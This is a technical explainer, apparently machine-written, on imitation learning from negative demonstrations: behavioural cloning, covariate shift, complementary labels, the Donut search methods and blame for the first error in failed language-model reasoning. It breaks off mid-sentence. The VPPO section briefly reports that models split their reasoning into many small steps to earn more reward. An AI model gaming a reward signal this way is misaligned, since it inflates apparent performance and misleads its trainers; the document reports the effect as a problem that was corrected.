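# Learning from negative examples in imitation: what a bad action rules out, and how much weight it should get

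## What is a negative demonstration, and why train on one?

Imitation learning methods train a machine to act by giving it recordings of someone who already knows how. Most of these recordings show behaviour to copy. A negative demonstration is a recorded action, or a whole recording, that someone has marked as one to avoid. Engineers use negative demonstrations in robotics, self-driving car research and language model training. A shared difficulty in these fields is that knowing an action was wrong is not enough to determine which action would have been right.

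Suppose a person drives down the middle of a lane for an hour while a computer records the camera images and steering angles, and an engineer then trains a neural network to reproduce the steering from the images. The recording has many views of the road from the middle of the lane but none from the edge, so the network has no examples of how to steer back. To provide them, the driver spends part of the hour deliberately swerving towards the verge and then turning back. The recording then also includes the turns towards the verge, which are mistakes. Beck, Papakipos and Littman (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, collected this kind of driving in a simulator. A person drove throughout, so the data could include the verge without a half-trained network having to steer there.

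The engineer can delete the bad turns, replace each with the steering angle the driver should have chosen, or keep them and mark them as bad. Comparing these options requires a few terms. A *state* is the information the machine has at a given moment, such as a camera image for a car or the text so far for a language model. An *action* is what the machine does next, such as setting a steering angle or writing the next word. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them.

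### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the recorded state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct output. Training adjusts the policy to minimise a number called the loss, and two losses are common.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, engineers mostly use the squared error. If the demonstrator took action a in state s and the policy's output is μ(s), the loss on that example is

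(a − μ(s))²

With a recorded angle of 0.2 and an output of 0.5, the loss is 0.09. For discrete actions, such as words, there is often no sensible distance to square, so the loss looks at the probability π(a | s) that the policy gave to the demonstrated action. This is the negative log-likelihood:

−log π(a | s)

A policy that gives the demonstrated word a probability of 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

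The squared error is a special case of the negative log-likelihood, and one step shows it. Let the policy give a bell curve over actions (a Gaussian) with its centre at μ(s) and a fixed width σ. Taking the negative logarithm of that curve at the demonstrated action leaves

−log π(a | s) = (a − μ(s))² / 2σ² + a constant

Neither the constant nor the factor 1/2σ² changes which μ(s) is best, so minimising one loss minimises the other. (If σ varied from example to example, a narrow curve would make the same miss more expensive, which is one way to think about giving an example more weight.)

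*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) derives the log-likelihood loss from the aim of bringing the policy as close as possible to that of an ideal demonstrator, as measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The only part of the divergence that training can change is the average of −log π(a\* | s), taken over the states the ideal demonstrator visits and the actions a\* that this demonstrator takes there. But the engineer only has a recording of a real person, whose action is a\* plus some error. If she uses that recording instead, the same loss trains the policy to copy the errors too, including large ones such as a driver's deliberate swerve.

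### Covariate shift

A flawless demonstrator would remove that problem but leave a different one. In most supervised learning, a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next input, but a policy's wrong action does. When the car drifts a little to the right, the camera shows a view that hardly occurs in the training data, so the steering gets less accurate and the car drifts further. The mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the trained policy meets is called covariate shift.

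Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a problem with training ALVINN, a small network that drove a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person who keeps to the centre of the road never shows the network how to get back there.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst case for how an imitating policy's mistakes compound. In this case, the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them on average. But after its first mistake, it may be in a state unlike any training example, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The policy has T chances to make that first mistake, each with probability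 ε and each leading to up to T further mistakes, so the expected total is up to T²ε. At an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no after-effects.

Some problems reach this bound, but in many tasks the extra cost is lower. Suppose the policy's error rate is ε in the states it reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Then the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows linearly with the task length T as long as u stays small. In driving, u is small when the car still has room to steer back.

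The problem can be worse in continuous control. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, study policies trained to imitate an expert under squared error, whose deviation from the expert's path can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They build on a proof by Simchowitz and others about certain systems that are stable under the expert's control but not necessarily otherwise. In these systems, no learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth if it learns only from the expert's own trajectories, so a better loss is not enough without different data.

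The usual check on a trained network, its error on recordings held back from training, does little to reveal any of this, because those recordings come from the same demonstrator and contain the same states. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a particularly misleading case, in which the network receives the previous steering angle as an input. In a smooth human recording, the last angle predicts the next one very well, so a network that mostly repeats it can have very low error on held-back data and still drive badly, because the angle it repeats when driving is its own. *Physical AI*, a survey from 2026, notes more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use. It recommends first checking things like which states the demonstrations cover, and does not conclude that supervised learning is at fault.

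These are all reasons to record bad states, but not yet reasons to learn from the bad actions that led to them. Imperfect demonstrations are one source of off-course states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a learner drifting into states that the expert never visited, or visited only because the demonstrations had flaws. But it's also possible to collect such states without recording a mistake as if it were a choice. In one method, which Zhang and colleagues analyse, the engineer adds random noise while the system carries out the expert's actions. The noise knocks the system off course and the expert's response is recorded, with no need to call the expert back for repeated rounds of correction. When a person steers into the bad states, however, the data also include the bad actions, and somebody has to decide what to do with them.

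### Delete, relabel or mark

Deleting the bad actions is the easiest option, because it leaves a clean set of good actions and the engineer can keep using the ordinary loss. But she loses data from the very region she sent the driver out to explore. Deletion removes every frame in which the car was pointing at the verge and had not yet begun to turn back, so the policy gets no guidance for those frames. She loses more data if she deletes whole demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that failed runs are usually excluded, although many consist of correct behaviour up to one local departure that caused the failure.

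Deleting mistakes also takes labelling work, because someone has to find them first. Sagheb and Losey describe judging demonstrations as slow and subjective, especially when there are thousands of them. Once someone has done that work, keeping a bad action with its label takes almost no more effort than deleting it.

Relabelling gives the learner the most information, because a corrected example shows what to do in a bad state. Behavioural cloning can use such examples with no change to the algorithm, but someone or something has to know the correct action. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, the current policy acts, and an expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it reached. The engineer adds those pairs to the data and trains again on everything collected so far. This directly addresses covariate shift, but it needs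 an expert in every round and lets an unfinished policy make mistakes in the world, which is risky with a real car.

Even a willing expert may not know the right action. Beck and colleagues stress that people find it hard to name the right steering angle when their steering doesn't affect the car. Drivers correct continuously by watching how the car responds, but a person labelling a recording can't see how the car would respond to the angle they choose.

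Sometimes geometry can supply the right action without an expert. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more, as if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or up to 6 degrees off its heading. For each new image, he computed the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. He was creating bad states with good labels rather than repairing bad actions, but without an expert, both require a formula for the right action. He had one because he knew where the camera sat relative to the ground and could use a simple model of steering, but an equivalent for folding a shirt is hard to imagine.

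Sagheb and Losey try to do without an expert or a formula. Their method surrounds each recorded action with nearby alternatives, out to a chosen radius, and training may settle on whichever of them make the whole dataset fit a simple, consistent policy. A larger radius gives simpler policies that may stray further from what the person showed. The method seems well suited to near misses, where the action was roughly what the person meant. It seems less suited to a deliberate swerve towards the verge, where the right action may have been to steer the other way.

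Marking requires less of the labeller than relabelling, because they need only say that the action was bad, and perhaps how bad, for instance as a feedback number f between −1 and 1. The idea that such marks are useful is older than the driving study. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a method by Shiarlis and others for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of copying actions. Their method favours behaviour whose features resemble those of the successful demonstrations and differ from those of the failed ones.

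Marking an action as bad causes a problem in training, because both of the usual losses need a target to move towards and a mark gives only something to move away from. Beck and colleagues kept the squared error and multiplied it by f, which reversed its sign for bad actions. Whether this is sound takes longer to answer.

### Where negative examples come from

That account depends heavily on whether the data are on-policy or off-policy. On-policy data are sampled from the policy being trained. In the latest round of DAgger, for example, the states are ones the current network has just steered into. Off-policy data come from another source, such as a person or an earlier version of the policy. The swerving driver's hour is off-policy because it was recorded before any training began. If training makes a policy less likely to take a bad action, that action becomes rarer in fresh on-policy samples,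 but it comes back on every pass through a fixed recording, however far the policy has moved from it.

Beck and colleagues caution readers about the term "off-policy". In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, off-policy methods generally assume that every action has some chance of being tried in every state. A fixed hour of human driving doesn't meet that assumption.

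Deliberate errors are the most controllable source of negative demonstrations, because the demonstrator decides which mistake to show and how dangerous to make it. *Ergodic imitation* (2021) used this approach to learn a task from three positive and three negative demonstrations by each of 24 participants. But a staged mistake is a guess about what might go wrong, and a trained policy may fail in some other way.

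*How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) notes that in robot learning, failed attempts accumulate while people are trying to record good demonstrations. In the air-hockey task that Sagheb and Losey use, a person teaching a robot arm may miss the puck, press the wrong joystick button or take a winding path to the target. People make these mistakes because the task is hard, they are hurrying or distracted, or a robot arm with many joints is awkward to move well. Since the recordings already exist, using them takes little work beyond labelling.

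Logs of machines in service add accidents and near misses that nobody would stage. These are hopefully rare, and they are off-policy for any new policy because a person or older software was in control at the time.

Negative examples are far more plentiful for language models. A model can write many answers to the same mathematics or coding problem, and a program can check each one by comparing its final result with the known one or by running tests on the code. Every rejected answer is a negative example, typically marked as a whole, with no indication of which line was at fault. The rejected answers are on-policy if the engineer trains the model on them at once, but off-policy if she stores them and reuses them after the model has changed, even though an earlier version of it wrote them.

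## What does a bad action say about the actions near it?

If an engineer marks only one exact steering angle as bad, the mark is almost useless, because the policy will hardly ever output exactly that angle again. The mark needs to cover nearby angles too, and how far it can extend depends on how quickly the quality of an action changes as the action changes.

Write Q(a) for how good action a is in some fixed state, and call an action acceptable if Q(a) is at least a threshold c. Suppose Q changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that for any two actions a and b

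|Q(a) − Q(b)| ≤ L·|a − b|

Suppose a recorded action a clears the threshold by a margin m. Moving from a to another action b reduces that margin by at most L·|a − b|, so every action within m/L of a is acceptable. If a instead falls short of the threshold by m, moving to b reduces the shortfall by at most L·|a − b|, so every action less than m/L from a is unacceptable. An action exactly m/L away might just reach the threshold.

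Smoothness lets a good example and a bad one classify equally wide ranges of nearby actions, but only the good example gives the policy an action to output. Suppose steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), with L = 2 and m = 0.4, so that m/L is 0.2, and the recorded angle is 0.3. If that angle was good, any angle from 0.1 to 0.5 is acceptable, but if it was bad, that same interval, a fifth of the range, is ruled out. That leaves the angles from −1 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 1, and the example gives no reason to prefer either piece or to think that both contain an acceptable angle. Four bad examples in perfect positions would leave a single gap 0.4 wide, and any acceptable angle would have to be in it. One good example gives an interval of the same width in which every angle is acceptable.

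The engineer rarely knows L, and this reduces the value of a bad example more than that of a good one. If quality can change very abruptly, m/L shrinks towards zero. The bad example then rules out only a single point in a continuum, while the good example still gives her one action to copy.

A bad example also rules out a smaller share of the possible actions when there are more dimensions. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, each with the same range as the steering, and the distance between two actions is the largest difference in any one joint. A bad example then rules out only the actions in which every joint is within a particular fifth of its range. That is (1/5)⁷, or about one in 78,000, of all possible actions. A good example still gives a usable setting for all seven joints.

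Smoothness implies that the nearest acceptable action is at least m/L away from the bad one, but it sets no upper limit on the distance. A near miss, where m is small, therefore rules out very little, and it doesn't imply that a good action is close by. That conclusion needs some other justification.

### Counting the information

The gap is easier to measure when the actions are discrete. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate actions is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Identifying the good action cuts the possibilities from ten to one, which gives log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits of information. Identifying one bad action cuts them from ten to nine, which gives log₂(10/9), or 0.15, bits. With 50,000 candidates, a plausible vocabulary size for a language model, identifying the good action gives 15.6 bits and identifying a bad one gives about 0.00003.

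Nine different bad labels together identify the good candidate, and the last of them provides a full bit because only two candidates remained. The information from a bad label also changes a lot if the candidates are not equally likely. If the learner had given one candidate a 90% probability of being good and it turns out to be bad, the label provides −log₂(0.1), which is again 3.32 bits. A negative example is therefore most informative when the learner was about to choose that action, and provides very little information when the learner already thought the action unlikely to be good.

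### Complementary labels

Behavioural cloning with discrete actions is classification, with each action as a class. Machine learning researchers have a theory of classification from bad examples alone. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) defines a complementary label as a class that an input does not belong to. If there are only two classes, a complementary label identifies the correct one, just as an ordinary label would, but if there are more, it only rules one out.

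Their main result is that complementary labels alone are enough for an unbiased estimate of how well a classifier would do against the true labels. This assumes that each label is drawn uniformly at random from the wrong classes. Accuracy is the simplest case. When a classifier picks the true class, it never picks the ruled-out one. When it picks one of the K − 1 wrong classes, the chance that it has picked the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). So if a classifier with ten classes picks the ruled-out class 4% of the time, its error rate is about nine times that, or 36%, and its accuracy is about 64%.

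The same reasoning works for a training loss. Let ℓ(y) be the loss if the true class were y, and let ȳ be the ruled-out class. The estimated loss on one example is

ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(K) − (K − 1)·ℓ(ȳ)

Since ȳ is equally likely to be any wrong class, on average the subtracted term cancels the loss on every wrong class and leaves the loss on the true class.

The subtracted term is an imitation loss with its sign reversed, which is what a naive engineer would try first. Ishida and colleagues allow only losses for which the sum in front of this term is the same whatever the classifier outputs, such as losses built from a sigmoid curve. The sum then has no effect on training, which only has to push the classifier away from the ruled-out class. The negative log-likelihood used in behavioural cloning doesn't meet this condition, because its sum changes with the output. *Complementary-Label Learning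 for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018) allows any loss, but the sum then has to stay in to counterbalance the subtracted term.

On a finite sample, the subtracted term can be larger than the rest, making the estimated loss negative even though the true loss cannot be. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) examines this problem. One remedy, from the 2018 paper, is to keep the estimate from going negative during training, which introduces some bias.

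Learning from only bad labels requires more data. The error bound that Ishida and colleagues prove shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, which is the fastest rate one can expect without stronger assumptions. But the bound also contains factors that grow with the number of classes. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 500 images per digit, each labeled with a randomly chosen wrong class, accuracy was about 95% with three digits and between 56% and 59% with all ten.

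Complementary labels, which name a class that an example does not belong to, worked better when added to ordinary labels than on their own. On another set of digit images, training on 54 ordinary labels per digit gave 43.7% accuracy, training on 488 complementary labels per digit gave 28.5%, and training on both gave 59.3%.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, work out an exchange rate for measuring accuracy. They have in mind questions too broad for any one expert, where a cardiologist may be able to say only that the problem isn't the heart. To estimate an accuracy of A as precisely as n ordinary labels would, an evaluator needs

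(1 + (K − 2)/A)·n

complementary labels. With ten options and an accuracy of 64%, that is 13.5 for each ordinary label. The rate gets much worse for a weak system with many options. When a language model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, it was right about 20% of the time, for which the formula gives 71 complementary labels per ordinary one. Yin and colleagues had 15, and the standard deviation of their estimate was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 7.1 from the ordinary labels.

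All of this depends on the wrong class being chosen at random. Yin and colleagues propose to guarantee this by picking an option at random and asking the specialist in that option whether it is the answer. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, collected complementary labels from human annotators and found that existing methods did notably worse on them than on artificial ones. They attribute this mostly to mistaken labels, but also to annotators naming some wrong classes more often than others. In imitation learning, the choice is even less random, because the bad action is whatever somebody or something happened to do.

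### Four meanings of "this was bad"

A feedback value of −1 can mean at least four different things, and an engineer who confuses them will train the policy on something the person giving the feedback didn't mean.

The most cautious conclusion from a bad action is that only that action was bad. This is the right assumption when quality changes abruptly from one action to the next, or when there is no useful measure of distance between actions. For example, if a language model answers a sum with 41 and a checking program rejects it, we can't infer whether 40 or 42 is correct. Most choices between words are like this, although some words are close synonyms, and if one is bad the other probably is too.

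Extending the mark to nearby actions requires a reason to believe in smoothness and at least a rough idea of m and L. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for steering, since two angles a degree apart have almost the same effect over a short distance. Beck and colleagues tried a version of this extension in their driving study by training a second network, FNet, to predict the feedback for any steering angle in a given image. The car took the angle with the best predicted feedback. Adding ten more bad marks at the same angle makes FNet's prediction that the angle is bad more confident, but doesn't push the car's choice any further from that angle.

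"Go the other way" is a much stronger claim, and it requires a direction, which distance alone can't provide. In an example from Beck and colleagues, the only recorded action is −1, which is bad, the best action is 1, and the policy currently outputs −2. Moving further from −1 takes the output towards −3 and makes the steering worse. A labeller can supply the direction. In the study's labelling scheme, Backseat Driver, the labeller turned a steering wheel to the left if the car should have been steering further left, and only had to get the direction and rough size of the correction right. In the earlier example with a bad angle of 0.3, "further left" rules out everything from 0.1 rightwards. But Beck and colleagues then turned each correction into a feedback number, and their main training loss pushed the policy's output away from a bad angle on whichever side it already lay. With seven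 joints, there are many directions away from a bad action, so "the other way" doesn't specify one.

Finally, the mark may mean that the action was worse than a named alternative. To justify this, someone has to compare the two actions in the same state. The comparison supports no conclusion about nearby actions, and both of the compared actions might be acceptable, or neither. But it does give the learner an action to prefer, which is why some replacements for a single negative weight use comparisons.

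### Searching close to the failure

None of these four claims gives the learner a reason to stay near a bad action. The best case for doing so comes from the roboticists Grollman and Billard (2011). *Donut as I do* treats a failed demonstration as an example of what not to do, but has the robot look for a better action close by. *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* states the method's two assumptions, that the person is trying to do the task and that they try to correct their failures. It cites a 1995 study by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, who found that 18-month-old children could learn a task after seeing only failed attempts at it.

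If both assumptions hold, several failures contain more information than one. Where the attempts agree, the person was probably doing that part right, and the robot should copy it. Where they differ, probably none of them was right, and their spread suggests how widely to search. (This is also a way of deciding which part of a demonstration to blame, a problem that needs a section of its own.)

The method replaces the usual bell curve around the demonstrated action with a difference of two bell curves:

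D(x) = γ·N(x; μ, Σ/r_α²) − (γ − 1)·N(x; μ, Σ/r_β²)

N is a Gaussian, μ is the centre of the failed attempts and Σ is their variance. Because r_α is smaller than r_β, the formula adds a wide curve and subtracts a narrow one. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, set γ to 2, so the density is twice the wide curve minus the narrow one. In one dimension, if r_β is twice r_α, the density is zero at μ and peaks on each side, about 0.96 of the wide curve's standard deviation away. In two dimensions the peaks join into a ring, hence the name Donut.

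The hole deepens and the peaks move outwards as the attempts disagree more. When the attempts agree closely, the density stays near an ordinary bell curve and the robot does roughly what the person did. At each moment, the robot uses its current joint angle to build this density over possible velocities, then moves at the most likely velocity it finds. If the robot's attempt fails, the system adds it to the data as another failure and tries again.

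Grollman and Billard tested the method on two tasks that used a single joint. In one, the robot had to knock a foam block from below so that it stood on end at the edge of a table. In the other, it had to hit a catapult so that a ball landed in a basket. For each set of failures, a person guided the robot's arm through two failed attempts, and the robot then practised without a score. It needed an average of 4.2 tries to stand the block up, over ten sets, and 6.7 to land the ball, over three sets.

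Grollman and Billard also ran a version with a score for each attempt, to compare it with an existing method called PoWER, which averages earlier attempts, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and adds random noise. On average, the Donut method needed 4.3 tries for the block and 7.7 for the basket, compared with 4.6 and 11.0 for PoWER and 5.2 and 3.5 for the human demonstrators. Grollman and Billard accept that the averages may not differ significantly, and put more weight on the Donut method's consistency. Its standard deviations were 0.48 and 0.58, compared with 2.17 and 5.29 for PoWER. Three sets of failures are very few for a claim about consistency, but the robot learned both tasks without seeing a success.

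It's less clear that the hole was responsible. PoWER also searches around the failures but has no hole, and on the block task it did about as well on average. The benefit may have come mostly from searching near the failures. IEEE Spectrum's *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* describes the method similarly, with the robot trying different things and the human failures helping to set the range of what it tries.

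### More dimensions

The original Donut method had several problems beyond one joint. The robot soon reached states that no human attempt had covered, and its search for the most likely velocity could get stuck on a minor peak. Two donuts close together could also fill in each other's holes, which made a known failure more likely. Grollman and Billard therefore moved from velocities to the settings for a whole attempt and built a single density called MultiDonut:

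P(x) ∝ N(x; μ₀, Σ₀) × ∏ₖ [1 − exp(−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ))]

The Gaussian in front of the product keeps the search near the human attempts as a group. Each factor corresponds to one failure, μₖ. The factor is 0 at that failure and approaches 1 further away, so the product is 0 at every failure, whatever the other factors are.

The tests used a simulated minigolf robot with up to four settings (the ball's position in two directions, the speed of the hit and its angle), and a more abstract task with one correct point. Six people supplied failures. When many settings led to success, all the methods did about equally well. The table shows the number of tries before the first success on one of the harder tasks with a single correct point.

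| Person (failed attempts) | Bell curve over all attempts, no holes | Same curve with equal holes | Bell curve around the last attempt, no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (7) | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G (8) | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| M (18) | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| K (33) | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| J (29) | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| D (9) | 147 | 80 | 45 |

The holes helped with four people's failures, though they saved only one try for J, and they made the results far worse for G. Searching around the last attempt was fastest for four of the six people, and Grollman and Billard found it the best approach overall. This supports their assumption that people correct their failures, since someone who is improving will tend to finish closer to the answer. The results give much less support to avoiding the failures. This is roughly what we would expect from the seven-joint calculation, because a hole of fixed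 width covers a smaller share of the space with every added dimension.

They also point out a problem that more data can't solve. A cluster of failed attempts could mean that the person thought success was close, or that the person had already tried everything there and the robot should look elsewhere. They suggest asking a person to grade the robot's own attempts as better, worse or no different.

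In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard later tried MultiDonut on a version of ping-pong. A robot launched a ball by hitting a catapult with one arm and tried to hit the ball with the other. Thirteen people played 266 rounds and succeeded in 53. The learner had to find the right delay between launch and strike, sometimes along with the launch speed.

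Rai and colleagues started some searches from five human attempts and others from five random points. If human failures are close to success, the human starts should do better. They did about as well as the random starts when the search had only the delay to learn, and better when it had to learn both settings, which fits the idea that human guidance matters more as the space grows. The search was also slower and less reliable with two settings than with one. But the five attempts could include successes. Rai and colleagues also judged most of the trials by their distance from the average of earlier human successes, and used the same distance to size the holes, so this was not learning from failure alone.

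On the real robot, errors built up in the motors, and a successful strategy stopped working after about four repeats. MultiDonut treated each new failure as a hole and moved to a nearby strategy, and it succeeded in five to eight of ten tries. Searching nearby was clearly justified here because the old strategy had just been working and the robot was changing gradually. Rai and colleagues tested this only with the delay.

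### How the bad example arose

The Donut method and the theory of complementary labels seem to disagree about what follows from a failure, but they start from different assumptions about where the failure came from. Bayes' rule covers both. If b was the bad action, the probability that g is the good one is

P(g | b) ∝ P(g) · P(b | g)

P(g) is the probability the learner gave to g being the right action before seeing the bad example. P(b | g) is the probability of getting b as the bad example if g is the right action. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* uses a table of these conditional probabilities, one for each pair of classes, to handle wrong labels that are not equally likely.

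Suppose the ten candidates from earlier are in a row, numbered one to ten, and number six is the bad example. If it was drawn at random from the wrong candidates, the other nine remain equally likely, and the label gives 0.15 bits of information. If it came from a person who aims for the right candidate and always misses by one place, equally often to either side, the right candidate must be five or seven. The same label then gives 2.32 bits and makes the neighbours much more likely, as the Donut method does.

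A deliberate mistake is probably not close to the right action. The driver who swerved on purpose picked an angle that was clearly wrong, so the right one was probably more than a degree or two away. If an engineer used the Donut method on that recording, the policy would learn to steer towards the verge slightly more or less sharply than the driver did.

A language model tries to get an answer right only in a loose sense. When a program rejects its answer, how close that answer is to a correct one depends on how good the model already is at that kind of problem. A stronger model's rejected answer may need one changed line, while a weaker model's may have nothing worth keeping. These examples could all enter a training set with the same feedback of −1, so whoever collects them needs to record how each one was produced.

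## Which part of a failed demonstration was bad, and compared with what?

Marking a whole demonstration as good means that its actions worked together, but marking it as bad implies only that at least one action was wrong, assuming the failure wasn't bad luck. If a failed demonstration has 100 steps, 99 of them may be worth copying, and a policy trained to avoid all 100 will unlearn those too.

Suppose an engineer has ten recordings of a robot arm fetching a cup, each 100 steps long. The first 60 actions are correct and identical in all ten. At step 61 the arm has to pass an obstacle. It goes left in four recordings and succeeds, and goes right in six and fails. If every step is marked +1 when its recording succeeds and −1 when it fails, each of the first 60 actions gets four positive marks and six negative ones, a total of −2. Training then pushes the policy away from 60 actions that every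 successful run needed. If six recordings had succeeded instead of four, the same 60 actions would have scored +2, although they would have been no better.

Small losses at each step compound. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time at each of those 60 steps gets through all of them 55% of the time. If the negative marks cut its accuracy at each step to 98%, its chance of getting through all 60 falls to 30%. To offset this drop, the chance of going left at step 61 would have to rise from, say, 40% to 74%.

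Real failures often have this shape, at least in language models. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers that models gave to mathematics problems during training. In 88% of them, at least one step was correct before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. In the wrong answers that *InT* (2026) examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so penalizing the whole answer would usually penalize at least 50 correct steps.

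Liu and colleagues also checked whether the correct openings were useful. They sampled 32 answers to each of 30 competition problems. On eight problems, all 32 answers were wrong, but the model reached the right result at least once when it continued from the correct opening of one of those answers. They drew 32 continuations from each opening, which could mean up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, so the model might also have solved some of the eight with more attempts from scratch.

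### Training on the first wrong step

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, modifies GRPO, a common way of training language models by trial and reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each answer 1 if its result is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average and rescales the result. Every word in an answer gets that answer's resulting score, and training makes the words more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

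In VPPO, the model numbers its reasoning steps and a second network scores each one. The first step to score below 0.8 counts as the first error. In a wrong answer, the words before that step get a reward of 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average, as before.

If two of eight answers are right and the correct opening fills 40% of each wrong one, GRPO gives every word in a wrong answer −0.25. Under VPPO the average is 0.4, so the correct openings get +0.1 and the rest gets −0.4. But if six of the eight answers are right, the average rises to 0.8 and the correct openings get −0.3. Training still makes them less likely, though it penalizes them less than the words after the error. Liu and colleagues prevented this for an instruction-tuned model by keeping the value for correct openings from falling below zero.

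VPPO averaged 35.4%, 38.0% and 44.8% accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks with three different models, compared with 33.7%, 36.6% and 42.9% for GRPO. An earlier method by Chen and others also looks for the first error, but uses it only to adjust the single score for the whole answer. It averaged 32.4%, 35.0% and 43.1%. So locating the error seems to have helped mainly when it was used to choose which words training made less likely. However, VPPO also rewards correct openings, and the gain could come from that.

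VPPO also had the side effect of making models split their reasoning into many small steps, which moved more text ahead of the first error and so earned more reward. Liu and colleagues reduced the splitting by not rewarding the last part of each correct opening.

Methods also differ in how they treat the steps after the error. VPPO penalises all of them. *Self-Explore* (2024) argues for penalising only the first wrong step, because the later ones may be sound reasoning from a wrong number, and making them less likely could harm the model's coherence. Step-DPO, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, keeps the correct steps before the error as context and trains the model to prefer a correct next step to the wrong one, which also shows the model what to do instead.

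The argument in *Self-Explore* looks right for driving. If a driver swerves towards the verge and then steers back, the correction comes after the first error and is the most valuable part of the recording.

### Finding the fault

A failure often becomes visible only after the step that caused it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts a model to identify the "originating step", because a model can misread a problem and still write several steps that look fine before the answer goes wrong.

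Automatic methods can make the same mistake. *My FAULT* (2026) used a language model as a judge to mark the decisive error in each of 300 failed runs by AI agents, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have saved the run. GiGPO, a method that assigns credit according to the states an agent passes through, put its largest penalty on that step in only 21 runs, and usually put it several steps too late. The FAULT method penalises only steps that a verified diagnosis of the failure cites, and its penalties landed closest to the judge's choices. But the judge was also a language model, so this measures agreement between two diagnoses. Changing the step and rerunning the task would be a more direct test.

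Recordings of human decisions have no numbered reasoning steps to check. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* outlines a method for them called CHALIDE, which sorts stretches of behaviour into strategies, looks for the points where a failed run diverges, and pushes the policy away from that run only at those points. The dissertation builds and tests a different, more cautious design, CCHAL, using records of hospital treatment and of students using a tutoring program.

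CCHAL uses failures to decide which moments in the successful runs to emphasize and to learn a reward that ranks successes above failures, but it never pushes the policy away from a failed action. For each moment, it finds the 15 most similar states from successes and the 15 from failures, then measures how differently people acted in the two groups. The measure is 0 if they acted alike and can reach 1 if no action appears in both groups. With two possible actions, if people chose treatment in 12 of the 15 success states but only 3 of the 15 failure states, the measure is about 0.21, after a small correction for limited data and before a final rescaling.

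Very ill patients get different treatment and die more often, so comparing them with healthier patients could wrongly blame the treatment for deaths caused by the illness. CCHAL therefore compares patients who were at risk of septic shock and recovered with patients at the same initial risk who did not, and handles those who started at low risk separately.

The dissertation measures how well each policy's actions overlap with the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

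| Method | Mayo Clinic | CCHS (hospital system) | MIMIC-III (intensive care) | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEMES, an earlier method | 0.744 | 0.517 | 0.883 | 0.617 |
| CCHAL | 0.794 | 0.605 | 0.890 | 0.633 |
| CCHAL without failures in reward learning | 0.540 | 0.468 | 0.776 | 0.623 |
| CCHAL without the comparison of actions | 0.545 | 0.468 | 0.769 | 0.633 |

The dissertation concludes that every component matters, and that blame matters less in tutoring because each student makes only ten decisions. The hospital results are less conclusive, because removing any one component leaves CCHAL well below THEMES, which has none of them. Something other than the value of each component may be causing these drops, so their size is a poor estimate of what the failures contributed. The hospital results also measure how well a method matches recorded treatment, not whether it improves patients'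 outcomes.

The fault in a failed demonstration is easier to find when the demonstration closely resembles a successful one, because fewer differences could have caused the failure. This fits a result in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, where choosing the failed robot demonstrations most similar to successful ones worked better than simply adding more failures.

### A bad demonstration as a slide downhill

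In *Anti Imitation-Based Policy Learning*, Sebag, Akrour and colleagues (2016) treat a bad demonstration as a sequence of states that get steadily worse, so they don't have to identify which action was bad. In their example, a bicycle starts in balance and the rider steers at random. The bicycle will eventually fall over, so on average each state is worse than the one before.

The learner fits a score U to the states, so that for a bad demonstration s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

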